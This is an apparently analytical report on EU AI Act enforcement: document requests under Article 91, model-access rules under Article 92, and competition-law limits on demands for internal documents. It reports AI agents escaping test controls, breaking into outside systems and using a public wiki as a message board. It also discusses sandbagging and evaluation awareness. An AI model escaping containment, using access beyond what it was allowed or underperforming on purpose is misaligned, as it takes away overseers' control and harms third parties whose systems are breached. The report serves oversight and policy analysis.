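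The AI Office cannot order a company to keep documents, and for records of internal decisions this may matter as much as its lack of inspection powers. The Code's ten-year retention rule covers technical documentation but not the messages in which staff argued about a release. A company that routinely deletes chats after a few months could lose those messages before the Office knows to ask for them, and Article 91 gives the Office no way to stop the deletion in advance. A power to question staff, or the interviews dropped from the Code's final text, would help the Office learn about doubts that nobody wrote down.

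A product inspection might still turn up material about a model. ChatGPT appears to be a system of the kind the Office supervises, since OpenAI develops both the product and the model behind it, and a safety memo could easily concern both. Article 75a lets officials use what they collect only for "the purpose of this Regulation". The regulation includes the rules for models, so this wording does not stop officials from using such a memo in a case about the model, though nobody has tested this. Officials would have to state a subject and purpose connected with the AI system, and they can enter only premises in the EU, while the American developers make many of their decisions in California.

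Employees can also report to the Office directly. A second notice under the same title, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, describes a tool that lets people who work with model providers securely report possible violations. Businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. A whistleblower could tell the Office that a safety group had objected to a release, and the Office could then request the record of that objection.

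### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent its first letters under Article 91 on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

The title is puzzling because Article 91 has no voluntary kind of request, whereas a "simple request" under Article 75a is one that a company may leave unanswered. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reports that companies must by law provide what the Commission formally requests. If a company does not answer, the article says, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The Commission therefore seems to have borrowed the two-step procedure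 it uses elsewhere. Under the wording of Articles 91 and 101, a company could already face a fine for ignoring the first request, although a second request would make the case for a fine much stronger.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how developers protect their models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. These questions are about practices, so a company could answer them with a written description and some supporting documents. Euractiv does not report any demand for minutes, internal messages or the file behind a particular release.

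The Commission sent a separate set of questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Here the Commission followed its preferred order, asking informally first and using its formal power when it got no answer.

Other reports use the figure of 30 differently. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counts more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia that received requests of any kind, and *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the same total. The accounts agree if most of the companies that received safety questions also received copyright questions. Euractiv's version is more precise and comes from an interview with Virkkunen.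 The figure doesn't show that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about dangerous capabilities, and far fewer companies develop models at that level.

The safety questions did not go to every leading developer. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them in previous months. Cornelißen, citing the news service Agence Europe, reports that the letters went mainly to companies without such informal contact. A developer could therefore avoid a formal request in August by talking to the Office voluntarily. This rewards openness, but it also means that the companies the Office knew best had, at that point, answered outside the procedure that carries fines for misleading answers.

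### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The informal approach came under strain after that summer's incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that more than 700 agents had escaped its controls, run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 1 October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations whose systems its agents might have accessed.

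Faisal reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The company blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner that had left the models connected to the internet. The test logs at both companies were thus the best evidence of what had happened, and each company had selected and interpreted its own logs before anyone else learned of the incidents.

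By September the Commission's tone was sharper. Cornelißen reports that its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order", and mentioned the power to recall models. A few days earlier the Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about another episode, in which the company's agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether it had sent either company a formal request.

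On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) summarises Euronews as saying that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives the same summary. Faisal instead writes that the Office found the companies' *published* documents insufficient. If Constantin is right, even the documents the companies shared privately had not given the Office what it needed.

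Faisal dates the formal requests to 14 October, but that was the day Virkkunen spoke about the Office's requests in Dublin, and Euronews published its report that morning. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that puts the requests in October without naming a day. Together, these sources suggest that the Office sent the requests in the first two weeks of October.

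It is less clear whether the questions about the incidents were separate from the August letters. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October, and repeated in Dublin, that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The August letters covered the same topics, and Virkkunen did not name any company in Dublin. Bloomberg's sources instead say the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and wanted to know whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Most likely, Virkkunen was describing the August requests, OpenAI and Anthropic received a second, more specific set in October, and some reports merged the two. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent both companies requests and received their replies.

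If the October requests were separate, the Commission waited about two months after gaining its powers before it formally asked about breaches it had known of since the summer. It may have learned enough informally in the meantime to ask better questions. But the case also shows a drawback of relying on voluntary disclosure, since the Office apparently had to start again with formal questions once it decided the documents were inadequate.

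On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried a Reuters story the same day, but that story cites Bloomberg and is not independent confirmation. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such tests.

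Opening a case would start the procedure that can end in a fine. It would not give the Commission any new way to obtain documents, because the Commission can use Article 91 both before and after a case opens. The Commission could reopen a case it had closed without a fine if it learned that it had relied on incomplete or misleading information, including any in the replies that the two companies have already sent.

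## Access to the model itself at the level of the developer's staff

The AI Office can learn from documents what a developer believed about its model, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the developer was right. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office run such tests, and a regulation of July 2026 allows the Commission to demand the level of access that the developer's employees have. That access covers the model, but probably not what employees have written about it.

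### When the AI Office may test a model

The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 92 gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk in order to investigate that risk, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, but it does not need the Board's consent.

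CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer and internet companies, wanted the rules to make clear that access to a model is "only a measure of last resort". This fits evaluations of compliance, where the Office has to seek documents first. But investigations of systemic risk have no such condition, so if the panel warned that a model could help someone attack a power grid, the Office could test the model straight away. It would have good reason to, because the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request safeguards under Article 93.

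A request for access must give the reasons for the request and much the same details as an information request. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026 about access to their latest models, before it could compel access. The Commission has confirmed only requests for information, so it has apparently not yet used its power to demand access to a model.

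### What the Commission can demand

The Act itself mentions access through APIs, the interfaces through which software sends a model prompts and receives its answers, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's implementing regulation of 20 July 2026 is far more specific. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Under Article 2, access may include:

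- "internal access", which the regulation does not define;
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model;
- "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

The last item covers every level of access, including that of the most privileged employee. If 2,000 people at a company can send prompts to an unreleased model and 30 can read its weights, the Commission could ask for the same access as those 30. Under the regulation, access is also "not limited to" employee levels, so the Commission could ask for something no employee has, such as a special testing interface.

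The company may not leave technical or other constraints in place that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which prevents a company from offering full access through a connection so slow that a large test would take months. The access must also be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and the company has to open only the elements of the model necessary for them. For example, the Office could check whether a model refuses to write malware by sending it prompts, but it would need to train a copy of the model further to check how easily someone who stole it could remove those refusals.

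The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's tests, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

### What companies and the Future of Life Institute asked for

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The final regulation keeps the broad list of forms of access in the draft text quoted by PPC Land (2026) and adds some procedural protection.

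| Point | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-level access | In the list | Still in the list, now with the words "not limited to" |
| Link to the purpose | No express test | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Logging | Companies may have to "disable and remove" it | Companies may have to "disable" it |
| Timing | "Timely and effective" access, as summarised in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* | Access without undue delay and within a set time limit |
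| Independence of experts | Contracts over the previous 12 months | Contracts over at least 12 months, earlier evaluations for the Commission, and a declaration of interests |
| Provider's say on experts | None | Reasoned observations |

The industry groups objected to almost every item on the list. CCIA Europe wanted API access to be the preferred method and deeper access to be treated separately because it could expose trade secrets. BSA (2026), a software association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the Commission to delete source code, weights and staff-level access from the list. The Commission could hardly have ruled out source code, which the Act names. BSA's case on weights is stronger. It argued that regulators require developers to guard their weights closely, and that a compulsory handover would contradict that duty and encourage similar demands from governments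 with weaker security or hostile aims. BSA thought the AI Office could achieve its aims through controlled API access with audit trails, joint testing, or secure environments that stay in the developer's custody.

BSA also wanted to limit infrastructure access to machines that the provider owns or controls. Many developers rent computing from cloud companies and may have no right to let an inspector in, and thousands of people unknown to the developer may be running an openly released model. The final text doesn't address this. The Commission also didn't accept BSA's proposal for a compulsory dialogue before each request for access. The business association AI & Partners, quoted by PPC Land, called staff-level access "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard" and wanted the words "necessary and proportionate" instead. The Commission kept the standard but added that access must be appropriate.

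The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the list. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, wrote on its behalf that naming weights and infrastructure would help avoid long legal battles over what the Act allows. The institute also wanted the draft to go further and provide express access to versions of a model without safety measures as well as the version with guardrails, because testing only the released version can hide what the model is able to do. It also asked for evaluation periods matched to the model's complexity and risk, with a power to extend them, and for the Commission to publish a summary of its findings.

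None of these three requests appears in Articles 2 to 4. The first may not have needed to be included, because developers' own testers commonly work with versions that lack safety training, so staff-level access should cover them. The Commission can also set a suitable duration in each decision. But there is no duty to publish, and no other rule compensates for that, so the public may never learn what an evaluation found.

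The sharpest disagreement was about logging. Uuk welcomed the power to switch it off, since a company that watches the Commission's tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe replied that logs are part of the cybersecurity the Act requires and that other regulators may also require them. BSA added that without logs a company cannot verify that evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose, and proposed a jointly agreed logging protocol. CCIA Europe suggested controlled testing environments.

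The words "to the extent necessary" allow a sensible compromise. A company could stop recording the Commission's prompts and the model's answers while keeping the alarms that detect someone copying the weights. But as the summer's incidents showed, test logs can be the best evidence of what a model did, so if the Commission tests a model's hacking ability with the company's logging off, its evaluators will need to keep complete records of their own.

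### Who does the testing

The AI Office's small staff could not do much of this work alone, so the Commission may appoint independent experts. Under Article 4, it normally publishes a call for expressions of interest, and it can create a standing list of experts to appoint without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts under the EU's general financial rules.

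When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and earlier evaluations for the Commission. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. Experts declare their interests and must stay independent throughout the appointment. They are bound by professional secrecy, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

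Under Article 3, a company may submit reasoned observations if it thinks an expert fails the criteria, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission has already appointed the expert by then, and nothing in the article suspends the evaluation in the meantime. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria, which is a high standard for a company that may know only that the expert once advised a competitor.

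CCIA Europe had asked for a right to object because companies may know of such ties when the Commission doesn't. It also wanted a ban on the same expert evaluating competing developers, compulsory and verified security, and deletion of data when an expert's contract ends. The final text takes earlier evaluations into account but doesn't ban them. It also applies the Act's data security rules to experts, including the requirement to delete data that is no longer needed. The association also opposed direct appointments from the scientific panel, arguing that the Act doesn't task the panel with evaluating models. The Commission had a sound legal basis for refusing, since Article 92 expressly allows it to choose experts from the panel.

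Uuk thought the draft's independence rules were too weak because they only told the Commission to consider the last 12 months, while the European Medicines Agency excludes experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Because few people can evaluate these models and many of them work for developers, Uuk proposed letting experts come straight from industry until 2 August 2028. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert, and the Commission would also consider ties to the company under evaluation from the previous three years. Experts would publish their interests and could not take a job with a provider for 12 months afterwards.

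The final text includes a declaration of interests and a power to end appointments, but no restriction on later jobs. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) illustrates the danger with an invented case in which a company offers its evaluator a far better-paid job during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The Commission's experts must stay independent during their appointment, which should rule out accepting such an offer while they work, but the regulation does not prohibit an offer made a week after the appointment ends.

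Bak-Coleman also points out that evaluators who depend on a company's invitation may soften their findings to get invited again. The Commission's experts have less reason to do this, because the Commission appoints them and compels the company to give them access. They could still face this pressure if they also do voluntary evaluations for the same company.

### What deeper access can reveal

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. Black-box access lets a tester send prompts and read the model's outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Grey-box access adds partial views of the model's internals and lets the tester fine-tune it, or train it further on chosen examples. White-box access lets a tester see and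 change the model's internal signals (activations) as it works, and use gradients, which show how small changes would affect its output.

Deeper access matters because prompting samples only a tiny part of what a model can do. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a tester who collects 100 answers has about a 10% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next piece of text is, the tester can calculate the chance of that answer directly. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. White-box methods can uncover behaviour that prompting misses, and may help to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

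BSA wanted the Commission to be able to "inspect" the system's state but not "modify" it, because it feared that evaluators might alter a live model. This wording would have ruled out some white-box tests, which work by changing a model's internal signals and observing the result. Evaluators can run such tests on a separate copy without touching the one that customers use.

Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access with information and time to form three levels.

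| Level | Access to the model | Information about internal tests | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, chain of thought, versions without safety training, filters on or off | The company's statements about its tests, including conflicting results | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling settings and filter responses | Detailed descriptions of the test methods | Significant jumps in capability |
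| AL3 | Also all activations and gradients, and direct access to the safety filters | Full internal reports and transcripts | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

They match these levels to the Code of Practice's standards of "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, with AL1 as the minimum, but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. Article 2 allows the Commission to demand everything in the second column, including AL3. A signatory that gives its chosen evaluators AL1 could therefore face a much deeper examination by the Commission.

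The evidence for the deepest access comes from models whose weights are public. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators using white-box methods on a closed commercial model. Deeper access also carries more risk. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and white-box access may let someone reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and having evaluators test it there. This would satisfy much of BSA's concern about custody, and Article 2 does not require the Commission to take a copy.

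More access to the model can't fully replace information or time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, testers can find obvious weaknesses but can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones.

In its report of 16 April 2025 on OpenAI's o3, as quoted by Uuk, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". It also reported "limited access to information about the model" that it needed to interpret its results. A low score could therefore mean that o3 lacked an ability, that METR had failed to elicit it, or that the model was deliberately underperforming.

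Uuk uses this case to argue for access to weights and infrastructure, but it better supports giving evaluators more information. METR complained of missing information, and Uuk concludes that detecting sandbagging would have required seeing the model's internal reasoning. Charnock and colleagues classify access to the chain of thought as black-box access, so OpenAI could have shared it without exposing any weights.

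### What evaluators have received since

OpenAI shared more with METR when METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025. METR could read the model's chains of thought and noticed that GPT-5 was somewhat aware of being evaluated, which would have been much harder to see from its answers alone. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI also confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. METR still had to rely on OpenAI's account of those results. Government testers in Britain and the United States received more technical detail, including the design and known weaknesses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards and several versions of their safety filters.

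In September 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies went much further and promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes this as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. It recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly, starting with how companies monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and pay that does not depend on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the promises might achieve little if companies withhold necessary access or ignore the findings.

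On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September. Apollo calls its project a pilot towards an embedded evaluation. Jotautaitė (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, sets out what Apollo wants such evaluations to test, including whether anyone would notice an internal agent evading its monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident properly. Testing disclosure requires access to company records as well as the model.

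The AI Office is considering what to expect from such arrangements. At a workshop in July, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces another workshop, on embedded evaluations, for January 2027. Its questions include whether evaluators should see internal deployment logs and incident records, and when a company may redact or delay evaluators' reports.

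### Whether staff-level access includes what staff write

Article 2 expressly gives the Commission staff-level access to the model, but does not mention the memos, minutes and messages in which staff discuss it. For example, an evaluator with access to the model alone could show in October that the model can break into a well-defended network. The test would not show whether the company's safety group already knew this in May, or what the group told the people who approved the release.

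A lawyer for the Commission could try to stretch the term "internal access" to cover shared folders and chat channels, which an employee's access ordinarily includes. The term is undefined and appears alongside source code, weights and infrastructure, so it presumably adds something to them. The company must also remove "technical or other constraints" that materially impede an evaluation, and METR's experience with o3 shows that missing information can be such a constraint. Article 92 requires providers to "supply the information requested".

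The narrower reading is still much stronger. Article 2 is titled "Access to general-purpose AI models", all its specific examples are technical, and its final paragraph refers to the "elements" of the model. The Act allows access to the model through technical means and tools, and an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act. The Act deals with documents separately in Article 91, under different conditions, and makes a company's internal procedures a subject for voluntary dialogue. Those provisions would have little purpose if a request for model access already covered the company's files. In its November call, the AI Office also listed "internal models, systems, staff and documentation" as separate things to which embedded evaluators would have access.

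The boundary may be hard to keep. Source code often contains engineers' comments, and its change history can show who weakened a safety filter and why. Evaluators with access to the code would see some of this reasoning without asking for it. They would probably also be entitled to the instructions they need to operate the company's internal tools.

Testing a model connected to office software could also expose the developer's internal messages. OpenAI's internally deployed models can reach the company's Slack messages. If the Commission tested one with the same tools that employees use, an evaluator could ask it to find staff discussions of a failed safety test. OpenAI could fairly object that its messages are not an element of the model. But cutting the connection would change the system under test, so the Commission might have to accept a copy connected to invented messages.

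Evaluating the model gives the Commission a safer way to obtain the developer's internal discussions. If its evaluators find that a model succeeds at cyberattacks far more often than the Model Report stated, the Commission can use that discrepancy to justify an Article 91 request for the original test results and the memos that interpreted them.

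## Where EU law limits a demand for internal documents

The Commission might ask a developer for "all documents considered by the committee that approved this model's release". No EU court appears to have ruled on a request under Article 91 yet. A ruling this early would be surprising, because the Commission sent the first letters on 24 August 2026, and the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, took almost three years to decide Meta's challenge to a comparable demand. The best available guide to the limits on such requests is competition law, under which the Commission has collected companies' internal documents for decades.

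The comparison has a good basis in the texts. The EU's merger rules require a request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a time limit, and Article 91 uses almost the same words. The General Court of the European Union has also extended this case law from one statute to another. In *T-1119/23* (2026), brought by the French media group Lagardère, it applied an antitrust precedent to a merger investigation "by analogy". The law firm Slaughter and May's *General Court rules on European Commission's document gathering powers in merger investigations* (2026) concludes that the Commission's document powers in the two fields now mirror each other.

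The main difference is that these competition cases start from a particular suspected infringement, and the courts ask whether a document could help to prove or disprove it. Under Article 91, the Commission only has to be assessing compliance, so a court would have less to judge the request against.

### Stating the purpose

The leading case on the reasons the Commission must give for a demand is *HeidelbergCement* (C-247/14 P). In 2011 the Commission sent the German cement maker a very long questionnaire about transactions in 12 countries over ten years. Its decision described the suspected conduct in general terms such as market sharing, price coordination and restrictions on imports. In 2016 the Court of Justice, the higher EU court, annulled the whole decision because these reasons were too brief and vague. The Court noted that the Commission had begun its inspections more than two years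 earlier and had already collected a lot of information, so it could have stated its suspicions more precisely.

Companies have found it hard to repeat this result. In *T-451/20*, Meta argued that the Commission had described its suspicions so loosely that its decision amounted to an unrestricted audit of the business. According to Alessi (2026), the General Court disagreed because the decision identified the suspected practices, their possible effects and the Meta products concerned. The Commission did not have to give a separate reason for each search term. Lagardère and its buyer Vivendi lost on the same point in June 2026.

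The Commission would be taking a risk if it told the AI developer only that it wanted to "assess compliance with the AI Act". It would do better to name the model and the duty it is checking, such as the Article 55 duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. It probably would not have to explain why it wants each document. But *HeidelbergCement* suggests that the Commission must give more detailed reasons the more it already knows. A developer that had spent months in dialogue with the AI Office and had already answered one formal request could fairly expect the next request to identify what was still unclear.

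A simpler problem is that the wording is imprecise. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides, so the company could answer that no committee approved the release. "Considered" is also unclear, since a member may have received a 200-page annex and never opened it. A company that can be fined for an incomplete answer has good grounds to ask which documents the Commission means.

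### Necessity and the search of staff messages

The Meta cases best show how much irrelevant material the Commission may collect along with relevant documents. They began after the UK Parliament published leaked Facebook documents about the company's use of data. Alessi recounts that the Commission first asked Meta for internal documents by category, in March 2019, and received only a handful when it had expected many more. That November it instead demanded documents that contained listed search terms and that certain employees had written or received in a set period. After months of negotiation, it issued new decisions in May 2020 that cut the number of employees from 58 to three.

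Meta went to court anyway, and handed over almost a million documents while its request for a suspension was pending. The search terms included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request* (2023), and refusing could have cost the company €8 million a day.

The General Court dismissed both of Meta's actions on 24 May 2023. It asked whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information might help it determine whether the suspected infringement had taken place. The court applied this test only to the search terms that Meta had specifically challenged. If one of those terms had been too vague, the court would have annulled the decision only for that term, and Meta would still have had to produce the documents that the other terms found.

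Meta appealed, arguing among other grounds that the General Court wrongly refused to assess whether the request as a whole was necessary, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024). The Irish Examiner's *Meta hits out at EU investigations over 'aberrant' requests for information* reported that Meta told the Court of Justice the case was about whether regulators' power has a limit and an effective judicial check. Conte replied for the Commission that competition authorities around the world commonly use search terms, and that the terms numbered in the hundreds, not thousands, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Meta slams EU's aberrant antitrust demands for data on Facebook* (2025).

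On 26 February 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the Court, proposed that it dismiss both appeals. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026) summarises his view that necessity cannot depend on purely quantitative criteria, and that a request can be lawful even if it brings in many irrelevant documents. The opinion does not bind the judges, and no judgment seems to have followed by early December. If they sided with Meta on the overall assessment, a developer could challenge the breadth of a whole request instead of having to challenge each search term.

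The committee's file is small compared with what the Commission demanded from Meta. It might contain dozens or hundreds of documents, chosen because they informed the decision under review, so the Commission would not have to guess at search terms. The Commission could easily suppose that the documents would help it judge whether the company had assessed the risks properly. A demand for an advertising budget in the same file would be harder to justify, but after *Meta* the company would have to challenge that item specifically, and a successful challenge would not protect the rest of the file.

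#### Personal information and private phones

Searching staff messages raises privacy problems that requesting a committee's papers mostly does not. In Meta's case, the Commission agreed to a virtual data room for documents that were unrelated to the business and contained sensitive personal data, such as details of someone's health or politics. Officials could inspect these documents under restrictions and decide whether they were relevant before adding any to the case file. The President of the General Court included this procedure in two interim orders in October 2020, and the Commission wrote it into its decisions that December.

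The data room did not cover documents that mixed personal and business information. Meta also challenges this omission in its appeal, but Rantos considers it lawful because the documents Meta cited contained no sensitive data and the Commission's access was subject to strict limits.

The Vivendi and Lagardère judgments go further. The Commission suspected that Vivendi had begun to control Lagardère before it was allowed to. In September 2023, the Commission demanded documents covering almost four years from 15 named people at Lagardère and anyone who had held the same posts. The demand included WhatsApp and Signal messages, drafts, deleted files that the company could still recover, and material on private phones and email accounts used for work at least once.

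The General Court accepted that the requests were likely to interfere seriously with private life, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Competition* (2026), a press release on the two cases. It upheld them because they were limited to certain people, a fixed period and defined search criteria, and included safeguards for sensitive data. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Procedural Themes In EU Merger Enforcement* (2026) adds that the judges allowed the Commission to demand entire conversation threads. They refused to require that a private phone had been used for work more than once, partly because people who break competition law may deliberately choose informal channels. Vivendi (2026) announced that it would appeal.

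That last argument applies only partly to AI developers. Cartels normally operate in secret, whereas the AI Act requires developers to assess risks and document what they do. The Commission would have a strong case for searching private phones if a whistleblower told it that safety staff had moved a dispute about a release to Signal. Without any such sign, a demand for every researcher's phone would go well beyond what seems necessary under Article 91.

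The committee request covers a message only if the committee considered it, for example because a tester's warning was attached to the papers. If the Commission extended the request to all messages about the release, it would be wise to name the senders, limit the dates and set up a data room from the start. Neither Article 91 nor the Commission's July 2026 procedural regulation provides for a data room, but EU data protection law and the right to private life bind the Commission regardless.

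A heavy workload is a weak ground for challenging a request. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that, under the *Cementos Portland Valderrivas* judgment, it does not by itself make a request disproportionate. A short deadline can be a stronger ground. In 2014 the General Court partly annulled a request to another cement company, Schwenk Zement, because two weeks was too little time to answer one set of questions.

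### Documents, facts and admissions

A company under investigation has no general right to silence in EU competition law. In *Orkem* (374/87), decided in 1989, the Commission had sent a French chemicals company questions about suspected fixing of prices and sales quotas by thermoplastics producers. The Court of Justice held that a company must supply the facts it knows and the documents it has, even if they help to prove an infringement. But the Commission may not force it to give answers that would amount to admitting the infringement, because the Commission has the burden of proving it.

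The Court then held that Orkem had to say when meetings took place and who attended, but the company did not have to describe the measures participants had taken to support price increases or their system for sharing out sales quotas, because by answering it would have admitted that these existed.

This limit probably applies to the AI Act with little change, since the Court derived it from the rights of the defence and the Commission can fine model providers too. It would protect almost nothing in the committee's file, because the company must hand over documents that already exist, even a slide that reads "we have not tested for this risk and the Code says we must".

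*Orkem* limits what the Commission can ask in written questions about the file. It can ask which test results the committee received and on what date. It should not ask "Why did you release the model when you knew your safeguards were inadequate?", because any direct answer would accept the accusation.

Many useful questions fall between these two. The Commission can ask a company that has not signed the Code of Practice to explain how it assessed a given risk, and a company that never assessed it can answer truthfully only by revealing the breach. A court would have to decide whether that answer is an admission in the *Orkem* sense or a failure to show what the Act requires the company to show. The Commission can largely avoid the problem by asking for the assessment itself, because a company that replies that it has no such document is stating a fact.

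### Advice from lawyers

The Court of Justice recognised legal privilege, the right to keep a lawyer's advice confidential, in *AM&S* (155/79). Commission inspectors investigating the zinc industry had asked a British producer, AM&S, for papers that the company said contained legal advice. In 1982 the Court protected the company's correspondence with outside lawyers and annulled the Commission's decision to that extent. It limited the protection to advice that the client sought for its rights of defence from an independent lawyer, meaning one it does not employ, who is entitled to practise in a member state.

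*Akzo Nobel* (C-550/07 P) concerned the condition of independence. During an inspection in Britain in 2003, officials copied two emails between a manager and a company lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar and was bound by its professional rules. In 2010 the Court of Justice held that privilege did not cover the emails. It reasoned that a lawyer who depends on an employer cannot be as independent as one in an outside firm, regardless of the bar's rules.

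American developers have more to lose from these cases than the European companies that brought them. US law generally protects advice from in-house lawyers, and an American developer may get most of its outside advice from American firms. On the wording of *AM&S*, advice from an outside firm whose lawyers cannot practise in the EU is no better protected than advice from the company's own legal department. The Commission could therefore demand an analysis of a release written by such a firm in California, even though the same analysis could be privileged if a Brussels firm had written it.

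A company cannot keep its safety work confidential just by copying in a lawyer. In an earlier judgment in the *Akzo* dispute, the General Court protected preparatory documents only if they were written exclusively to seek outside legal advice. A test report sent to both the release committee and a law firm would fail that condition. But a slide that merely repeated an independent EU lawyer's advice could stay confidential, because the General Court extended privilege to such internal notes in *Hilti* in 1990.

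In a 2024 Luxembourg tax case (C-432/23), the Court of Justice held that the right to private life protects consultations with a lawyer in every field of law. A memo on whether a release is lawful often predates any investigation. The Commission might therefore argue that the memo has nothing to do with the rights of defence, but the 2024 ruling weakens that argument. The ruling did not extend privilege to in-house lawyers.

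### What the committee's file would yield

The request would produce most of the safety evidence, but as worded it would miss some of the most useful papers.

| Document | Probable result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and reports on safeguards | Stands | The company's risk assessment rests on them |
| A written objection circulated before the meeting | Stands | It is an existing document, however damaging |
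| Minutes of the meeting | Outside the request | The committee produced them and did not consider them |
| Launch timetable | Stands if the Commission gives a reason | It can show whether testing had enough time |
| Pricing and advertising plans | Might fall | They have little bearing on a duty under the Act |
| Memo from the company's own lawyers | Stands | *Akzo Nobel* |
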